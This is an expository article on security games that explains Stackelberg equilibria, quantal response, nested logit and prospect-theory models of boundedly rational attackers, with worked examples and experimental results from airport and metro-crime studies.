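# Quantal response and other models of boundedly rational attackers in security games

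## Security games and the perfectly rational attacker

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has fewer guards than places to guard, and an attacker, who picks one place to attack. The defender assigns the guards at random, but is more likely to guard some places than others. Before choosing a target, the attacker learns those probabilities but not where the guards will be that day. The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. From 2007 on, American police and federal agencies used it to schedule checkpoints, dog patrols and air marshals.

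Solving such a game requires some view of how the attacker chooses. The standard theory makes the simplest assumption, that the attacker is perfectly rational and always picks the target with the highest expected payoff, given the odds. People do not reliably behave that way, and around 2009 researchers began to replace this attacker with ones who make mistakes, misread probabilities or care about other things. They built these attacker models for airports and ports, and later for wildlife parks. A newer and much less settled question is whether they also fit people who jailbreak AI models, which means using inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

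### The game and its payoffs

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) and *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) use the same notation for the game. The defender has M guards and more than M targets. The coverage of target i, written xᵢ, is the probability that a guard is protecting it when the attack comes. The coverages of all the targets add up to at most M.

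Each target carries four payoffs. The attacker gets a reward Rᵢᵃ if he finds no guard there and a penalty Pᵢᵃ if he runs into one. The defender gets a reward Rᵢᵈ if a guard meets the attack and a penalty Pᵢᵈ if nobody does. Averaging over the two cases gives each side's expected payoff from an attack on target i:

Attacker: Uᵢᵃ = xᵢ Pᵢᵃ + (1 − xᵢ) Rᵢᵃ

Defender: Uᵢᵈ = xᵢ Rᵢᵈ + (1 − xᵢ) Pᵢᵈ

Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, so each side's reward is always larger than its penalty. The payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, and the game need not be zero-sum. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or about its propaganda value, and neither need matter much to the defender.

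The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it is guarded, not on where the other guards are. This is what makes large games solvable. Three guards can be assigned to eight targets in 56 ways, which a computer can list. For ten guards and a hundred targets, *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) puts the number at about 17 trillion. If any guard can go to any target, the defender can work with a hundred coverage probabilities, one for each target, instead of the assignments.

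Here is a game small enough to solve by hand, with one guard and two targets:

| Target | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty | Defender's reward | Defender's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 1 | −9 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

A successful attack on A gains the attacker more, and harms the defender more, than one on B. Suppose she splits the guard's time evenly. A is then worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 8 = 3 to the attacker and B is worth 1, so he attacks A, and her expected payoff is −4. Posting the guard permanently at A does a little better, because he then attacks B, which is unguarded, and her payoff is −3. Her best split must give A more than half of the guard's time, but not all of it.

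### Moving first

In both of those attempts, the defender fixes her odds and the attacker then reacts to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with two firms. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. In security games, the commitment represents a patrol policy that an attacker can study for weeks before he acts.

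Showing one's hand looks like a handicap. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, use a tiny game to show why it can be an advantage. In each cell the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, because a pays her more whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is c, so she gets 2. If she commits to b beforehand, the follower prefers d and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, he still prefers d, and she averages 3.5.

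The leader can earn slightly more. The follower has no reason to switch from d until she plays a with probability above two-thirds, and at exactly two-thirds she earns about 3.67 if he stays with d. But c and d are then worth the same to him, and if he chose c, she would earn about 1.67.

In security games, the attacker is often indifferent between targets. If he clearly prefers one target, the defender is usually wasting protection elsewhere, so she moves it to that target until another becomes equally attractive. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) treats such ties as a recurring feature of these games. The theory therefore needs a rule for what the attacker does when he is indifferent.

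### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The usual rule is generous to the defender. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium:

1. The defender's coverage is the best available to her, given how the attacker will respond to each coverage she might choose.
2. The attacker always responds with a target of highest expected payoff.
3. When several targets tie for highest, he picks the one that is best for the defender.

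A weak Stackelberg equilibrium keeps the first two conditions and turns the third around, so that ties go against her.

For the example game, let x be the coverage of A, which leaves 1 − x for B. The attacker's expected payoff is 8 − 10x from attacking A and 4 − 6(1 − x) = 6x − 2 from attacking B. The two are equal at x = 0.625. Below that point he prefers A, where the defender's expected payoff is 10x − 9, so she gains by raising x. Above it he prefers B, where her expected payoff is 1 − 4x, so she gains by lowering x. She therefore chooses coverage of 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1.75 from either target.

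An attack on B now gives the defender an average payoff of −1.5, which is what she expects because the attacker chooses B in equilibrium. An attack on A would give her −2.75.

One technical justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that every Stackelberg game has a strong equilibrium, but some have no weak one. The example game has no weak equilibrium. Under the pessimistic rule, where the attacker breaks ties against the defender, she gets −2.75 at a coverage of exactly 0.625 and almost −1.5 just above it. She can improve on any coverage above 0.625 by moving slightly closer to 0.625, so she has no best choice.

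The other justification is practical: the defender can usually make the attacker choose the target she prefers by giving up very little expected payoff. If she puts 0.63 on A and 0.37 on B, A is worth 1.70 to the attacker and B is worth 1.78, so he chooses B in his own interest. Her expected payoff is −1.52, and she has given up 0.02 to be certain of his choice. This is a good argument, but it requires an attacker who notices a gap of 0.08 between two targets and acts on it every time.

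It also requires a guard who can go anywhere, and real guards often cannot. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so covering one flight means covering another. Guo and colleagues constructed a game with four targets and one such guard. In the strong equilibrium, the defender's payoff is −1/3, but no small change to her guarding probabilities makes the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants him to hit. With such changes she can secure at best close to −2/3, while a quite different strategy would secure almost −1/2. The attacker is still perfectly rational, so the shortfall comes only from the tie-breaking rule. Guo and colleagues warn that an agency relying on the inflated figure might pay for too few guards, or the wrong kind.

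With several defenders, the rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is not well defined, because it doesn't specify which defender to favour. In an example from *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), each of two defenders assumes that the attacker will hit the other, and so concludes that its best response is to protect nothing.

### What each side has to know

The attacker in this model needs to know only the coverage and his own payoffs. The defender needs to know his payoffs as well as her own, but Korzhyk and colleagues concede that in practice she generally does not know his exactly.

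If the attacker cannot observe the coverage, both sides in effect move at once, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, including every game where each guard covers a single target, the defender's strong Stackelberg coverage is also a Nash equilibrium coverage. The defender can therefore use the same coverage probabilities whether or not the attacker can observe them.

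In the example game those odds are again 0.625 and 0.375, but in the Nash equilibrium the attacker hits A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, which leaves the defender with about −1.86. The whole difference between −1.86 and −1.5 therefore comes from the convention for how an indifferent attacker breaks a tie.

### From the airport to the bare target

The theory went into use quickly. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR, a program that the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use on a trial basis in August 2007. It chose where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November 2007 it also assigned bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability, but it assumed that every type was perfectly rational. Guo and colleagues count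 it among the systems that built in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Two later systems, IRIS for the Federal Air Marshal Service and GUARDS for the Transportation Security Administration, also assumed perfectly rational attackers.

Yang and colleagues call this assumption a reasonable starting point for a first generation of systems. That seems fair, because a police force has little data on terrorists and assuming the most capable opponent sounds cautious.

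The assumption of a perfectly rational attacker isn't always cautious, though. Such an attacker is capable but completely predictable, and the defender's optimal strategy takes full advantage of that. Kiekintveld and colleagues call the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff the attack set. Adding coverage to any target outside that set changes neither side's equilibrium payoff, because the attacker would not choose it anyway. Their fast algorithm, ORIGAMI, therefore gives such targets no coverage.

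In the example game, ORIGAMI starts with the target that has the highest attacker payoff when unguarded, which is A at 8. Coverage of 0.4 lowers the attacker's expected payoff at A to 4, the same as at an unguarded B. The algorithm then divides the remaining 0.6 of the guard's time between the two targets so that their payoffs stay equal, adding 0.225 to A and 0.375 to B. It stops when the guard's time runs out, with both payoffs at 1.75.

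Suppose there is a third target, C, where a successful attack gives the attacker a payoff of only 1 but the defender a loss of 20. Lowering the attacker's expected payoff to 1 at both A and B would take 0.7 of a guard at A and 0.5 at B, or 1.2 guards in total, but the defender has only one. C therefore stays out of the attack set and gets no coverage.

This strategy is exactly right against a perfectly rational attacker, because any time spent guarding C would be wasted. But if the attacker chooses C one time in ten, for whatever reason, and otherwise attacks B as predicted, the defender's expected payoff falls from −1.5 to −3.35. Her expected loss more than doubles because the strategy put all the protection where the theory predicted an attack.

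If human attackers have regular weaknesses, a defender who assumes they are perfectly rational cannot exploit them, which is Yang and colleagues' second complaint.

### Three ways to relax the assumption

In their 2010 paper on robust solutions, Pita and colleagues describe the standard attacker as acting with "infallible utility maximizing rationality". They say a defender facing a real attacker may be unsure whether he will choose his best option, how accurately he has observed her strategy, and what he stands to gain. Algorithms at the time, including ARMOR's, addressed only the last of these, by allowing for several types of attacker. Later models replace the perfectly rational attacker with one who differs from him in roughly these ways.

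The mildest change to the perfectly rational attacker is to add noise to his choice. He still values the targets correctly and favours the better ones, but he sometimes picks a worse one, more often when the difference is small. At 0.63 and 0.37 in the example game, such an attacker would go to A nearly as often as to B, so the defender would gain very little from her small adjustment.

In a second kind of model, the attacker reliably picks the target that looks best to him, but his perception of the odds and payoffs is distorted. A coverage of 0.375 may seem higher or lower to him than it is, and the prospect of losing 2 may weigh on him more than the prospect of gaining 2. The targets with equal expected payoffs therefore no longer look equally good to him.

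Or he may have a goal other than maximising expected payoff. He might choose B simply because it is guarded less often, and give little thought to the payoff from A.

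## Attackers who choose with noise (quantal response)

Quantal response is a formula that turns the targets' expected payoffs into the probability that the noisy attacker chooses each one. In the example game, these payoffs are 3 for A and 1 for B at equal coverage.

### From lights and sounds to games

The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They were rarely wrong when the difference was large, but their answers became nearly random as it shrank. L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 built mathematical models of such judgements. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing a light or sound is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities. With payoffs in place of intensities, the attacker would pick A with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

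Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative. They also note that its choice probabilities change when every payoff rises by the same amount, even though this doesn't change which target is better or by how much. For example, adding 10 to both payoffs lowers A's share to 13/24, or 54%. Replacing each payoff U with exp(λU), where λ is a positive number, fixes both problems, because exponentials are always positive and an added constant cancels out.

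Economists call this exponential version the logit rule. Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s to study individual decisions such as which route to take to work. The psychologists had mostly thought of the randomness as variation within one person, who might answer differently the next time, while economists usually used it to represent differences between people that the statistician could not observe.

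Both readings make sense for attackers. If 82% of attacks go to A, each attacker may be wavering between A and B, or 18% of them may have private reasons to prefer B. The difference matters to a defender if the same people keep coming back, but not if she expects a single attack from a stranger.

### Deriving the logit rule

The formula follows from a simple story about mistakes, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, call the structural approach. Suppose the attacker judges target i to be worth Uᵢ + εᵢ/λ. Here Uᵢ is the target's true expected payoff to him and εᵢ is a random error, independent of his errors about the other targets. He then picks the target that looks best. The errors all follow the same extreme-value distribution, in which the probability of an error no larger than z is exp(−exp(−z)). The rest takes four steps:

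1. The target that looks best has the largest λUᵢ + εᵢ, and therefore the smallest value of Tᵢ = exp(−λUᵢ − εᵢ).
2. Tᵢ is larger than some number t exactly when εᵢ is less than −λUᵢ − ln t. By the formula for the errors, the probability of that is exp(−t × exp(λUᵢ)).
3. A waiting time has this same distribution when the event occurs at a constant rate of exp(λUᵢ), like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Choosing a target is therefore like waiting to see which of several counters clicks first.
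4. The chance that a given counter clicks first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

So the probability that the attacker picks target i is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The extreme-value distribution is there mainly for convenience. Normally distributed errors give a similar curve, known as probit, but no formula this simple.

With two targets, only the difference between their payoffs matters, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−λ(U_A − U_B))). At equal coverage the difference is 2:

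| λ | Probability that he attacks A | Probability that he attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.76 | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

At λ = 0 every target has the same weight, exp(0) = 1, so the attacker chooses at random. This corresponds to errors so large that the payoffs don't affect his choice. As λ grows, the best target's weight increases relative to the others, and in the limit he never picks a worse one.

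Coverage affects a target's weight through the attacker's expected payoff. Yang and colleagues write the weight of target i as exp(λRᵢᵃ) × exp(−λ(Rᵢᵃ − Pᵢᵃ)xᵢ), so equal increases in coverage at a given target cut its weight by the same proportion. At λ = 0.76, raising the coverage of A by 0.1 reduces A's weight by 53%. The same increase at B reduces its weight by only 37%, because the attacker has less to lose there from meeting a guard.

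Under this rule, the attacker also sometimes attacks target C, which is worth only 1 to him if he succeeds and which the standard theory leaves unguarded. If the defender keeps her strong Stackelberg coverage, the attacker's expected payoff is 1.75 from either A or B. With λ = 2, he then attacks C about 10% of the time. With λ = 0.76, he attacks it 22% of the time, and she loses 20 each time, so her expected payoff is about −6.1 instead of the −1.5 that the standard theory predicts.

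### Who makes the mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought the rule into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their version, every player chooses noisily by the rule and expects the others to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities are a noisy response to everyone else's.

Suppose the two sides in the example game move at the same time, both with λ = 0.76. In the only quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the guard is at A 67% of the time and the attacker is at A 35% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side errs, the figures are 62.5% and 29%. Finding the QRE requires solving for both probabilities together, since each depends on the other.

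Security games apply quantal response only to the attacker. The defender picks her coverage without noise and the attacker sees it before choosing, so the formula gives his probabilities directly. Yang and colleagues justify this asymmetry by arguing that the defender has a computer to work out her strategy, and that noise on her side could only hurt her because the attacker responds to whatever she does. That is reasonable for an airport with scheduling software, but less so for a manager who divides a security budget by judgement. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) studies a case closer to the manager's. Its defender splits money between two sites and has her own λ, and the lower it is, the less likely she is to find the best split.

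Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, call the defender's best commitment against a quantal response attacker a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. It needs no rule for breaking ties, because the logit formula gives tied targets equal probabilities of attack, however large λ is. At coverage of 0.625 and 0.375 in the example game, the attacker chooses A half the time, and the defender gets −2.125 rather than the −1.5 of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Even at 0.63 and 0.37, the attacker would need a λ of about 57 to choose B 99 times in 100.

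Rahman and colleagues measured the same discrepancy in a case study of decoys on computer networks. The strong Stackelberg solution left five targets tied under one way of scoring vulnerabilities and nine under another. Assuming that the attacker broke ties in the defender's favor overstated her payoff by about half a point in the first case and about seventeen points in the second.

As λ goes to infinity, the defender's best payoff approaches the strong Stackelberg value, provided that some small change in her strategy makes the attacker strictly prefer the right target. No such change exists in Guo and colleagues' four-target game. Even when the payoff approaches that value, it may not do so steadily. In the example game, she can secure −1 against a random attacker and almost −1.5 against a nearly perfect one, but only about −1.86 at λ = 0.76. Rahman and colleagues found the same dip in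 their networks, where a moderately confused attacker did more damage than a perfect one.

### Why λ has no fixed scale

The size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, because λ appears in the formula only multiplied by a payoff. λ alone therefore does not measure how rational an attacker is. If the payoffs in the example game were in tenths of a point, A would be worth 30 and B 10, and an attacker with λ = 0.76 would almost never choose B. To describe the same 82% and 18%, λ would have to be 0.076. An estimate of λ from a game with payoffs between 1 and 10 can't be applied to a game in dollars, or in lives, until somebody converts the units.

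Converting payoffs to different units is easy, but raising the stakes themselves is harder to handle. With a fixed λ, multiplying every real payoff by a hundred should make mistakes almost disappear, but people do not seem to behave that way. Goeree and colleagues remark in their 2005 paper that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred.

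One remedy is to let the errors multiply the payoffs rather than add to them. The weight of each option is then its payoff raised to a power, which is a version of Luce's ratio rule. An attacker chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1 as he would between 30 and 10. But payoffs must again be positive, and adding a constant to them again changes the choices. Security games have penalties, which are negative payoffs, so they would need some adjustment first.

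λ also changes from game to game for other reasons. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested in 2000 whether a single λ could hold across several games and, as *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) notes, rejected it. Other experimenters found that the best-fitting value shifts as players gain experience. So λ is better understood as a description of certain people in a certain game than as a trait that they carry around with them.

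### Near-copies of a target

Under the logit rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two targets is exp(λ(U_A − U_B)), which depends only on those two targets. Luce took this property, now called independence of irrelevant alternatives, as an axiom. The economist Gerard Debreu objected to it in 1960, and the problem he identified is easy to reproduce in the example game.

Suppose A is an airport terminal with two identical doors, and an analyst lists the doors as separate targets. Each has the same coverage and payoffs that A had, so each is worth 3. The attacker still has to choose between terminal A and terminal B, but at λ = 0.76 the formula now puts the probability of an attack on terminal A at 90%, up from 82%, and on B at 10%, down from 18%. The new door should have taken its attacks from the old one, but the formula reduces the shares of the old door and of B by the same proportion,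 45%.

The property also matters when the list of targets is sensible. If rangers start patrolling one valley heavily, then under the rule, the displaced poachers spread over all the other sites in proportion to the attacks those sites already get. But a poacher who knows the area might well move to the next valley.

Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, borrow a solution from transport research, the nested logit model. The targets fall into groups, called nests, and the attacker first chooses a nest and then a target inside it. Their example is a forest with thousands of possible places to attack, where it is more natural to suppose that he settles on a sub-region first. The value of nest n is summed up in Wₙ, which adds up exp(λU) over its targets, and the probability of target j in that nest is

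qⱼ = [Wₙ^σₙ / Σₘ Wₘ^σₘ] × [exp(λUⱼ) / Wₙ]

The first bracket is the probability that the attacker chooses the nest, and the second is the probability that he then chooses the target within it. The parameter σₙ lies between 0 and 1, and if it is 1 for every nest, the formula reduces to ordinary quantal response.

With the same σ for both terminals, the attacker's sensitivity is λσ to differences between terminals and λ to differences between doors. If λσ stays at 0.76, he is as sensitive as before to the choice between terminals, and the second door multiplies the weight of terminal A by 2^σ instead of 2. Terminal A then gets 87% of the attacks at σ = 0.5 and 83% at σ = 0.1, close to the 82% it got as a single target.

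Grouping targets requires someone to decide which ones belong together, adds parameters to estimate, and makes the defender's strategy harder to compute. The evidence from security games that it helps is also thin, since Mai and Sinha demonstrated the advantage with simulated attackers, not people. Rahman and colleagues keep the plain rule because it is simple, and accept that their attacker evaluates each target independently. That assumption is probably fine for eight airport terminals but harder to justify for a forest divided into thousands of squares.

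### Can it explain any behaviour at all?

By the early 2000s, QRE had a reputation for fitting experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (*American Economic Review*, 2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok asked how impressive that was. They proved that if the analyst can freely choose the distribution of the errors, QRE can match any behaviour in any single game exactly, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

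For example, suppose that at equal coverage target A is worth 3 to an attacker and target B is worth 1. His error about A is always zero. His error about B is +3 with probability 0.9 and −27 with probability 0.1, so it averages to zero. When the error is +3, B looks like 4 to him and he attacks it. He therefore picks the worse target 90% of the time, yet he still counts as maximising payoff plus an unbiased random error.

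The two errors in that example have different distributions, but requiring them to have the same distribution does not solve the problem. Suppose the error about A is uniformly distributed between −15 and 15, and the error about B is the same number plus 3, wrapping round to the bottom of the range whenever it would pass 15. Both errors now have the same distribution, and the attacker still chooses B 90% of the time. Requiring the errors to be independent as well as identically distributed rules out such constructions.

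Haile and colleagues point out that their proof also covers a single person making a choice, so it applies to the security-game version, in which only the attacker errs. They argue that a good fit in one game means little until one knows what behavior the assumptions about errors would have ruled out. They did not conclude that QRE is wrong.

Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 primer, call the critique irrelevant in practice because virtually every application assumes independent and identically distributed errors. With the logit rule, that leaves one parameter, λ, to fit. In a game with eight targets, λ has to account for seven freely varying shares, which is a demanding test. A game with two targets at one fixed coverage hardly tests the model, because some λ will reproduce any share for A from 50% up to nearly 100%. The data could only show whether the attacker favours the better target.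 Haile and colleagues make a similar point about a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey had used, in which the logit form rules out little more than much weaker assumptions do. They suggest computing what the model could have fitted before treating a good fit as a success.

The more general answer came from Goeree and colleagues in 2005, in response to an early draft of the critique. Instead of specifying the errors, they put four conditions on the choices themselves and called the result a regular QRE:

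1. Every option has some chance of being chosen.
2. Choice probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
3. If an option's payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
4. An option with a higher expected payoff is more likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff.

The attacker who prefers B nine times out of ten violates the fourth condition, monotonicity. Monotonicity holds whenever the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options does not change their joint distribution. Independent, identically distributed errors are a special case.

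These conditions rule out many patterns of play. Goeree and colleagues take a game of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, and raise the first player's prize for one of the two matches from 1 to 9. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities are then consistent with any regular QRE. The conditions also imply that the first player will choose the action with the bigger prize more often than before the raise. In the Nash equilibrium, his probability of choosing it stays at one half, because it depends only on what keeps his opponent indifferent. Several laboratory experiments have found that players do choose the action more often when its prize is raised.

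The nested model corrects for near-copies, but it can violate monotonicity, the fourth condition. Suppose terminal A has ten identical doors, with σ at 0.1 and λσ at 0.76. Terminal A then gets 85% of the attacks, or 8.5% per door, and B gets 15%. B draws more attacks than any single door even though it is worth less. This behaviour is sensible, but it violates monotonicity. Haile and colleagues note that nested models also violate interchangeability by design, so an analyst who groups targets has to find testable predictions elsewhere.

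One way to test quantal response is to compare attacks across games. Haile and colleagues show that if the distribution of errors stays the same when a target is removed, no remaining target should be attacked less often. If the distribution also stays the same when payoffs change, a target whose payoff rises while the others stay fixed should not be attacked less often either. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) turns this kind of reasoning into a statistical test that does not assume any particular shape for the error distribution. In its simplest form, the test multiplies each option's change in payoff between two games by its change in probability and adds up the products. Under quantal response, the total must not be negative.

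Such comparisons require the distribution of errors to stay the same from one game to the next, and the trouble with λ suggests that it does not when the stakes change a lot. Security games suit these comparisons because a defender can change the attacker's expected payoffs through coverage alone, without changing any reward or penalty. An experimenter can therefore show the same people the same targets under several different coverages and test whether a single λ fits all of their choices.

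## Attackers who misjudge probabilities and losses (prospect theory)

An attacker who follows quantal response makes random errors that, on average, favour no target over another. Prospect theory describes errors in a particular direction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) as a more realistic account than expected utility of how people choose between gambles, such as attacks on different targets.

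### Gains, losses and distorted odds

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they have now. Anything above that point is a gain and anything below it is a loss. Yang and colleagues set the attacker's reference point at zero, so every reward in their games is a gain and every penalty a loss. The value function then gives the worth of an outcome C to him:

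V(C) = C^α if C is zero or more

V(C) = −θ(−C)^β if C is negative

With α and β below 1, each extra point matters a little less than the one before. With θ above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which psychologists call loss aversion. Yang and colleagues take the usual values, 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for θ, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). In the example game, the reward of 8 at target A is then worth 6.23 to the attacker, and the reward of 4 at target B is worth 3.39. The penalty of 2 at either target is worth −4.14, so losing 2 affects him more than winning 4.

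He also misjudges the odds. The weighting function turns a probability x into the weight it carries in his decision:

π(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the attacker weighs probabilities correctly. Yang and colleagues use 0.64 as the usual value, which gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.12 and a 90% chance a weight of only 0.74. At this value, he overweights probabilities below about 35% and underweights those above it. The weights of two complementary events need not add up to 1. For example, if a target is guarded with probability 0.625, he gives a weight of 0.507 to its being guarded and 0.366 to its being unguarded.

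### A score for each target

Yang and colleagues combine the two functions into a score for target i, which they call its prospect:

score = π(xᵢ) V(Pᵢᵃ) + π(1 − xᵢ) V(Rᵢᵃ)

This is the attacker's expected payoff with weights in place of probabilities and values in place of payoffs. He attacks the target with the highest score. At the strong Stackelberg coverage of 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B, the scores are:

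| Target | Contribution of the penalty | Contribution of the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.507 × (−4.14) = −2.099 | 0.366 × 6.23 = 2.279 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.366 × (−4.14) = −1.514 | 0.507 × 3.39 = 1.717 | 0.20 |

Both targets have an expected payoff of 1.75, but their scores are close to zero, mostly because of loss aversion. Loss aversion also puts B ahead, because the penalty is the same at both targets but carries more weight at A, which is guarded more heavily. If θ were 1, so that losses and gains counted equally, A would score 1.35 and B would score 1.04.

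Loss aversion would also make him easier to deter if he could choose not to attack and get a payoff of zero. Coverage just above 0.655 on A and 0.422 on B makes his scores for both targets negative, so about 1.08 guards would deter him. Deterring a perfectly rational attacker would take coverage of 0.8 on A and 0.67 on B, or 1.47 guards.

The reference point also affects the scores, and the theory doesn't require it to be zero. An attacker who had counted on earning 2 would see the reward at B as a gain of 2 and the penalty as a loss of 4. The scores would then be −2.09 for A and −1.85 for B, a gap about ten times as wide.

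### All the attackers or none

With the reference point at zero, B leads by 0.02, and the model predicts that every attacker will choose it. If the defender moves half a percentage point of coverage from A to B, the scores become 0.21 for A and 0.18 for B, and the model predicts that every attacker will choose A instead. The defender's expected payoff drops from −1.5 to −2.8.

No real group of people would switch like that. A deterministic rule cannot represent B being slightly more popular than A, or people choosing more consistently when the gap between them is wide. The model of a perfectly rational attacker has the same defect. Prospect theory changes which target ranks highest but still assumes that everyone picks it.

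This also makes the predictions fragile. To fit the four parameters to security games, Yang and colleagues had 80 people choose targets in 35 games, then tried 320,000 combinations of values and kept the one that correctly predicted the most choices: α = 1, β = 0.6, θ = 2.2 and γ = 0.6. These values look similar to the usual ones, but in the example game they raise the scores to 1.23 for A and 0.74 for B. The model now predicts an attack on A, and a defender who kept her equilibrium coverage would get −2.75. Against this attacker she would need coverage of about 0.67 on A. With new participants, more than 70% of choices differed from the model's prediction under either set of values.

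The obvious fix is to replace expected payoffs with the scores in the logit rule, so that the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ). With λ = 0.76, B's 0.02 lead gives it 50.4% of the attacks, and moving the half point of coverage gives A 50.5%. The value and weighting functions account for the direction of the attacker's errors, and λ accounts for their scatter. However, an analyst has to estimate λ again for these scores, and has five parameters to fit instead of one.

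### Two shapes of the weighting curve

With γ at 0.64, the weighting curve has the shape of a reversed S. It climbs steeply near 0, flattens in the middle and climbs steeply again near 1. An S-shaped curve does the opposite, with small probabilities counting for less than they should and large ones for more. The table compares the standard curve with an S-shaped one that Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, fitted to people's choices:

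| Actual coverage | Weight on the standard curve | Weight on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The defender's best patrol depends on which curve attackers follow. If they follow the standard curve, light coverage deters more than its true probability would suggest, so 5% coverage deters like 12%. Heavily guarded targets are less safe than they appear, because attackers give too much weight to the small chance of finding no guard. If attackers follow the S-shaped curve, light coverage deters very little, and the defender gains the most by raising a target's coverage into the middle range. Under this curve, 90% coverage deters almost as well as certain protection.

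Yang and colleagues could not have found the second pattern because they only tried values of γ between 0 and 1, which cannot produce an S-shaped curve.

### Thieves on the metro

Abbasi and colleagues studied opportunistic crime, such as theft on trains, where an offender moves around looking for a chance instead of planning one attack. They built an online treasure hunt on a metro map with six stations. Each station held between 2 and 10 stars, and two officers patrolled three stations each. Players could see the number of stars and the share of time that officers spent at each station, but not where the officers were, unless they ran into one. Players earned a station's stars if they arrived when it was unguarded, and there was no penalty for arriving when an officer was there.

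Every player had 100 units of time and spent some of it on travel. After each visit, the game had a 10% chance of ending. The analysis covers 167 people, recruited online, who passed two screening games and then played four maps. They received a dollar plus a cent per star.

The researchers fitted their models to 70% of the data and predicted the rest. Several were versions of subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), in which a weighted sum of features replaces the expected payoff. The features here were the stars at a station, its coverage, its distance and its number of connections. The best plain version used one set of weights when the player could see an officer and another when he could not. Abbasi and colleagues then replaced the coverage in that sum with a distorted version of it:

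f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

In this formula δ raises or lowers the whole curve, and γ again sets its shape. Prediction errors, as the root-mean-square gap between predicted and actual shares of moves, were as follows:

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational player | 0.196 |
| Quantal response | 0.187 |
| SUQR with two sets of weights | 0.170 |
| The same, with distorted coverage | 0.164 |
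| The same, with distorted coverage and a value function for stars | 0.164 |

The best fit had δ = 3.4 and γ = 1.6, which gives the S-shaped curve in the table of weights. The curve crosses the true probabilities at about 12%, so players reacted too little to coverage below that level and too much to coverage above it. The value function measured the stars at the next station against those at the current one, so leaving 10 stars for 2 counted as a loss of 8. This function was also reversed, since with α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and θ = 0.4, players felt a loss of 2 stars only about half as strongly as a gain of 2.

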